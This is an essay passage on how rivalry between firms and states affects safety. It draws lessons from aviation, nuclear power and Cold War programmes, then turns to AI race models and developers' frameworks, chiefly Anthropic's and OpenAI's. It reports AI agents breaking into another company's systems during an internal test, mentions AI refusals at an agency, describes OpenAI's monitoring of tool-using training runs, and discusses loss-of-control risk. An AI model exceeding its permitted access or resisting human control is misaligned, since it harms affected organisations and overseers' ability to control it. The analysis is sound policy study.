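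The Berkeley research shows that people can stay very careful for decades despite constant operational pressure. But the researchers chose three organisations that had succeeded, none of which could lose its customers to a cheaper competitor. These cases are therefore better evidence of how danger affects a competent organisation than of how rivalry does.

Airlines are a harder test, because they compete fiercely on price. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the United States lifted its economic controls on airlines in 1978. Over the three decades in her data, accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year, which is about as large as the drop associated with a typical improvement in an airline's profits. The progress continued, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

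Passengers are not the main enforcers of airline safety. The economist Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that mainstream airlines have similar safety records, partly because the market for safety works badly. Airlines also have to meet common federal standards. Regulators can ground a plane or an airline, independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and pilots can report errors confidentially. Because airlines make millions of flights a year, small failures reveal most weaknesses before they kill anyone. The 737 MAX crashes showed that even this system can fail when a regulator relies heavily on the manufacturer.

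American nuclear companies built a comparable system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other companies learn them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all the companies.

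The industry had other incentives besides fear for its reputation. If the damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the responsible plant's own insurance, the law requires every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. In addition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had already criticised that plant repeatedly, but the plant had not changed, which suggests that inspection by peers works much better when somebody else can stop the work.

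Unplanned reactor shutdowns became far less common in the following two decades. Federal regulation also tightened after 1979, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. The system still missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor. The regulator had let the owner postpone the inspection by several weeks, and its inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

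About half of America's reactors later passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in a competitive market. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety improved after the sales. An idle reactor earns nothing, so measures that prevent shutdowns also protect revenue. This supports the optimists, though mainly for safety measures that are also profitable.

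### Where AI development fits

AI developers resemble all of these organisations in some way, depending on the danger. When a chatbot gives wrong answers or a coding tool deletes files, customers who may leave tell the developer within hours. Developers can learn from such failures much as airlines learn from minor incidents, and competition may well push them to.

AI developers get far less feedback about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might one day escape its developer's control. A developer could release ten models with weak safeguards against such dangers, see no disaster and conclude that the safeguards were sufficient. NASA at least had damaged shuttle seals to examine after each flight. A developer can look for warning signs in tests and near misses, but someone has to decide which results count, often as a release date approaches.

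Outside testers are only a partial remedy if the developer chooses and pays them, because a tester may expect to lose work after reporting an unwelcome result, just as a garage may lose a regular customer by failing their car. The Chilean evidence supports assigning a tester to each developer, or using a tester that has no competitors.

The nuclear industry's experience is encouraging in one respect, since a disaster at one AI company could also bring public anger and strict rules on the others. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without helping a rival take their business, and they could usually pass approved safety costs on to their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and some of what they know about safety would also help a competitor build a better model. They have no common insurance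 fund like the reactor owners', and no American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

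## How states have treated safety under rivalry

A government that fears a rival state may accept dangers that no company would, even though it has no shareholders to please or customers to lose. The best evidence comes from the Cold War, because historians can now read some of what officials kept secret at the time.

### Anthrax from a secret laboratory

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military complex in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of more than a million people. Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the complex that day, and livestock died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

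The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit what the complex was for. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had heard from others that one shift removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without knowing it was missing.

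If Alibek is right, the leak was a blunder, not a deliberate choice to save time. The state failed more seriously by handling the spores inside a city without an independent inspector, and then by not telling doctors what they were treating. Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had a secret programme, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet scientists misjudged their rival, as do the sensible firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that take each other for fanatics.

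### Nuclear weapons on alert

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test Perrow's pessimism about complex systems against the Berkeley researchers' optimism. He described a long series of close calls in a record that seemed to favour the optimists, because no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

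Several nuclear safety failures happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order to take off, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway until an officer drove out to stop them. In Montana, crews hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service bypassed safeguards against an unauthorised launch.

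Only the Montana case clearly involved cutting corners. The faulty alarm instead shows that an ordinary defect becomes far more dangerous when forces are on high alert. Sagan also found that commanders tended to conceal accidents or blame them on junior staff, so the organisation learned less than it could have. He was looking for close calls, and the total risk they posed can't be estimated from his book. But it does show that the absence of a disaster was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

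### Submarines that have to surface

The US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that a submarine will keep water out and can recover from flooding. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963.

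Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains how the programme works in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery from it, which keeps the inspectors' task manageable. Inspectors require records of measurements or tests for every certified part and do not accept an expert's opinion that a part is probably fine. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. Under SUBSAFE, the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement and can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable.

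Even the Navy made an exception to its SUBSAFE programme for the submarine *Scorpion*, because it wanted the submarine at sea. It postponed part of the required work and limited how deep *Scorpion* could dive. *Scorpion* sank in May 1968, killing all 99 men aboard. Nobody has established why, and the postponed work may have had nothing to do with it.

SUBSAFE did better even though submarines were among the most secret things the United States owned, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference. SUBSAFE's inspectors had full access and could keep a submarine in port. Safety also served the Navy's purpose, because a submarine lost to an accident cannot fight, and the people at risk were the Navy's own crews. For nuclear forces, safety conflicted with readiness, because a weapon that can be fired within minutes is also easier to fire by mistake. In Sverdlovsk, most of the danger fell on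 townspeople who knew nothing about it.

Rivalry did not stop Americans from proposing strict limits for civilian nuclear power either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a far lower target for new designs. He thought that experts should measure risks and that society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use talk of a race with China to justify weaker standards for military AI than those set in the nuclear age. They are right that a race does not force a country to abandon its standards, although Sagan's cases show that the armed forces did not always meet those standards.

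### Speed as American policy

Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out its AI strategy in a January 2026 memo. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended. He told officials to make new models available within 30 days of their public release, and to add terms permitting any lawful use to AI contracts within 180 days.

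Few officials have ranked speed above safety as openly as Hegseth did in his memo. The memo is strong evidence of what he wanted, but it does not show which tests, if any, his engineers dropped as a result.

President Trump has been less consistent. In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this remark as a sign of the danger. The same month he said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November, Trump told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Trump is thus willing to accept some economic loss for safety, but he judges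 how much is acceptable by the industry's profits rather than by the danger.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The single-page agreement is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Each company promises four layers of control:

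- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
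- A committee of independent board members will receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, presents the Accord as a move away from that approach and toward what the president called "self-policing".

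Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Two months after the signing, the Accord had produced a timetable, but it was too early to judge the audits.

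Outside auditors who report to the board could tell directors things that managers might prefer to withhold. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government will not appoint a common auditor, and the Accord does not specify a single way of testing. A company that chooses its own auditor and helps to write the standards has some freedom to seek a lenient assessment, as a driver does when choosing a garage for an inspection. SUBSAFE's inspectors can keep a submarine in port, but the Accord's published terms give no auditor the power to stop a release. The terms also set no limit on the speed of development, which is why Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race.

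### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also press a developer to loosen restrictions. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic later sought assurances in negotiations that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that existing models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons.

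The talks failed, and on 27 February Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department bar a supplier's products from its contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, but the company accepted use for all lawful purposes. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

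On 27 August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its designation as a supply chain risk did not meet the terms of the relevant law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

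On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this second law does not require a supplier to have bad intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), they also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted this designation. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

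The department has a serious argument that a supplier able to veto some military operations takes over part of the responsibility that elected leaders and their officers bear for them. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the court cited, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the models after delivering them. The department could also have bought from another supplier. Instead, it designated Anthropic, which barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon and made the restriction far more costly for the company to keep.

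This case bears on whether developers are free to be careful, not on whether they cut corners, because Anthropic did not give way. A developer willing to lose a contract over a danger it sees may still face a government that can take away its other customers and a competitor ready to take its place. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

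### China's rules and what its developers publish

China regulates AI companies more directly than the US federal government does, but its rules mainly concern content. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company whose public service could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard for testing such services requires, among other things, that a model refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and at most 5 percent of a set it should. Many of the forbidden answers are political, so passing the test provides little evidence about whether a model could escape human control.

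Chinese officials have begun to address the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses both dangers, but it is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

China's developers have published less about extreme risks than the leading American ones. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In a 2025 *Nature* article on its R1 model, DeepSeek included safety tests and acknowledged that users can trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to make explosives. But when the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, graded developers in December 2025, it found no published safety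 framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The most detailed Chinese framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" for abilities such as cyberattacks and self-replication. In its first tests, in July 2025, the laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed them.

Publishing little does not prove that a company does little, since it may run tests privately. Nor does it prove that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and cite research concluding that American companies and officials created most of the story of a race to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell fairly advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. However, Alibaba's chief executive,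 Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Some Chinese companies may be racing even if the state is not. American officials who assume that the state is racing could still push it into a race, much as Alibek's colleagues justified their work by citing an American programme that no longer existed.

### Talks between the rivals

The two governments agreed in late September 2026 to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting that its aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

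Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government included the agreement in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Nobody has published a definition of a "major" action or a way to check compliance.

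The understanding also does not restrict the race to develop AI. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead. Rivals can evidently agree on a narrow rule when neither has to give up much, but both would have to give up far more to slow development.

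### Whether self-interest could stop a race between states

Many people think a slowdown in AI development is impossible. They argue that if the United States stops, China will continue and gain a decisive advantage, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that racing could even help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to gain such a lead without provoking a war, and then want to use it for safety. They see little sign that the present government would want to.

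*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would harm both states. A pausing state is slower but runs no such risk. The model assigns a value of 1 to a safe victory and −C to a loss of control. In the most hostile version, a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely.

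Suppose the states are equally capable and small differences in capability matter a lot. If the rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, and pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9.

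The table gives the equilibria, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. In the second row, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Position | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| States level | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | C above 8.9 |
| One state well ahead | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, follower races | C above 3.6 |

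When the states are level, the middle region works like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. A smaller prize also helps. If a state that loses safely keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the limits for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as global supremacy is good. A government that accepted the 15 percent figure should therefore pause even if its rival did not, yet neither government has paused. The simplest explanation is that leaders believe the danger is much smaller. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 to 2025. Trump's statements since then suggest that he does not yet share the public's concern.

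The model's assumptions also favour a moratorium. It assumes that pausing removes all danger and that one of two pausing states still wins safely, so a "pause" is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a lasting ban. Each state chooses only once and acts as a single decision-maker, and no third country takes part. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

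The pessimists also make assumptions. Racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does only if the state regards losing the race as nearly as bad as losing control of AI, or thinks losing control is very unlikely. If it believes neither, its choice depends partly on whether it trusts the rival to stop, and trust requires a way to check. The incident channel may help each government learn of the other's accidents, but it would not reveal whether the other had slowed down.

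## What AI developers promised and what they changed

Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company, but several companies publish safety frameworks and keep the old versions online. Anyone can therefore compare a developer's promises with its later actions, or with the promises that replaced them.

Anthropic's first framework required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026, version history). It also extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests.

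People often confuse breaking a promise, rewriting it, and correcting a badly designed rule. Anthropic broke a promise by finishing a test late. It also rewrote the promise before the next deadline, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. That may have corrected a badly designed rule, since a thorough test every six months can be worth more than a hasty one every three. A rewritten promise deserves the most suspicion when the developer would soon have had to keep the old version, the new version is easier to keep, and the developer's reason has more to do with cost or competitors than with a flaw in the old rule.

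### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

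The pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the later changes, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it could not drop.

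Anthropic defined the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. It had promised to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped this promise, saying that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels.

The next change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a new model. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers the theft of a model. The old wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded every sophisticated insider and everyone a state had compromised.

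Anthropic says in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it narrowed the standard because it expected the danger from biological weapons to come from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and thought few employees could steal a model. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. Because it waited until the week before the standard took effect, outsiders cannot tell whether it had found a flaw in the standard or found that it could not meet it.

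### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three reasons.

Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

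Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected that by the time it reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and be ready to act, but it found that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

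The uncertainty of the tests is a flaw in the old design, but the other two reasons concern what governments and competitors do. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it, rather than breaking it, largely because it expected competitors not to pause.

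### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal its models or use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises more modest measures, including ambitious security research, complete records of its important development work and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

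Few companies publicly distinguish as clearly as Anthropic between what they think a danger requires and what they promise to do about it. If Anthropic carries out only its own plan, it will keep its word but do less than it believes the industry needs. It would then resemble Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer", which knows of a useful safeguard but leaves it out because of its rivals.

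Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which are set out in an appendix to the July 2026 version. The appendix uses "highly capable" to mean able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
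| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too |

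Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a large lead or if its rivals also hold back. These are roughly the situations in which developers can be careful, according to the mathematical models of competition. Anthropic has made no promise about a close race against a careless rival, where the models predict the most danger.

The rewrite also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which the company says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic defends a decision mainly by arguing that competitors' models are already creating the danger, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

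Critics put more weight on what Anthropic removed. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode. Calvin objects that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with new laws, with nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and accepting a conflict with the Pentagon. Zvi agrees that these were substantial. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but a company that does so can still drop a promise that would have required larger ones.

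### A threshold reached nine months later

The timing of Anthropic's rewrite matters because the higher thresholds may not have been years away. In March 2025, Anthropic had said that AI capable of a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would require security strong enough to resist theft by states. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out a lower threshold, for AI that could do the work of a junior researcher. The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect two weeks later.

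Anthropic then revised the definition of dramatic acceleration twice. In April it explained that it meant a doubling in the speed at which AI improves, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally improve training ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean two years of progress in one, or a factor of 81. In July it added that progress has to be faster than before, so AI tools that only made up for a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold.

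Both changes have a rationale, since Anthropic wants to detect when AI progress starts to accelerate itself, although the July revision made the threshold harder to reach as the company was approaching it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR, which had access to extensive private data, found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

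On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. However, the policy's rules on outside review apply to models that cross the threshold, so a finding about the company's general progress may not trigger them.

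Under the 2025 policy, the same finding would probably have required Anthropic to have security that could withstand state attackers, or to stop. The current policy required much less. Anthropic still postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The promise that applies to a clear leader therefore probably did not require this delay. A developer that drops a promise to pause can evidently still pause, but rivals can no longer rely on it to do so when they decide whether to slow down themselves.

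Revisions do not always loosen a policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic was considering another revision, this time to preserve human control over the development of new models.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The framework covers severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It rates a model "High" if the model could help cause such harm in a known way, and requires safeguards before release. It rates a model "Critical" if the model creates new ways to cause such harm, and requires safeguards during development as well.

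OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements and clearer guidance. The update also introduced a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, judge that lowering its requirements would not add much to that danger, and announce publicly that it is doing so. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

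These conditions are stricter than a right to copy a rival, and OpenAI could not use the clause in secret. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. Developers that adopt a similar clause may also each lower their safety standards to just above those of the least careful developer, much as the players in Polborn's model all end up equally lax.

The 2025 framework also did not prepare OpenAI well for the dangers of 2026. It concentrated on what a model might do after release, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had not been monitoring all the training and internal runs in which models could use tools, and had concentrated on those it considered riskiest.

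OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its stronger models with tools. An automated detector checks the model's internal activity at each step and passes suspicious cases to more thorough systems, which alert staff. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. This gives some idea of how much computing power OpenAI had been saving, intentionally or not, before it required the monitoring.

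In the same post OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. This looks like a fix for a badly designed policy, and it makes the company's work slower and more expensive. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new edition by mid-November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that the company was still rating new models under the old categories on 5 November. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release.

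A framework also needs people to carry it out. The *Financial Times* reported in August that a month earlier OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Other developers' conditions

The table shows the frameworks of three other American developers as they stood at the end of 2025.

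| Developer | Framework | Condition tied to rivals | Main change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, with much less value if others do not adopt them | In September, added harmful manipulation and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Counts a danger only if Meta's model would uniquely make it possible | First published in February |
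| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None in its main thresholds, which are fixed test scores | Final version in August, three months after xAI's own deadline |

Meta's condition is easy to overlook because it does not mention competitors. A Meta model that could help an amateur carry out a serious attack might fall below the threshold if a rival had already released a model that helped just as much, because Meta's would no longer be the only way to get that help. One company's careless release could therefore relax another's duties without any change to the written policy.

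There is a reasonable case for such conditions, because a developer that withholds a model may protect nobody if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But two similar models can do more harm than one, because an attacker blocked by one company can turn to the other, and it is harder for a single government to have both withdrawn. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to overestimate how dangerous its rivals' models already are.

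xAI's delay is simpler to judge. In February 2025 it published a draft and promised a final version within three months, and it took about six. That was a broken promise, though a small one compared with neglecting a safeguard.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the tests said that staff and outside groups had less time and fewer resources than before. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one of the testers said that they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. For o3, which was about to launch, some testers had less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure.

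OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He had a point. The number of days is a crude measure of testing, because a computer can now run overnight what once took a team weeks. Shah also argues that companies need not repeat every test just before a launch. But automation helps less with finding unexpected abilities, such as those the GPT-4 tester described, which people found by spending time with the model. METR, an outside tester of o3, also said that it had worked in a relatively short time and might have missed some of the model's abilities.

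The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised to make specially trained versions of its models to see how much harm a determined person could do with them, but had done this only to a limited extent, with older models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests. Four days after the article, it published a new framework that required them only for models whose inner workings it planned to release, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out. OpenAI must have written most of the framework before the article appeared, so the change was probably not a response to the article. But the company had apparently neglected the promise before rewriting it, which is worse than rewriting a promise that has not yet come due.

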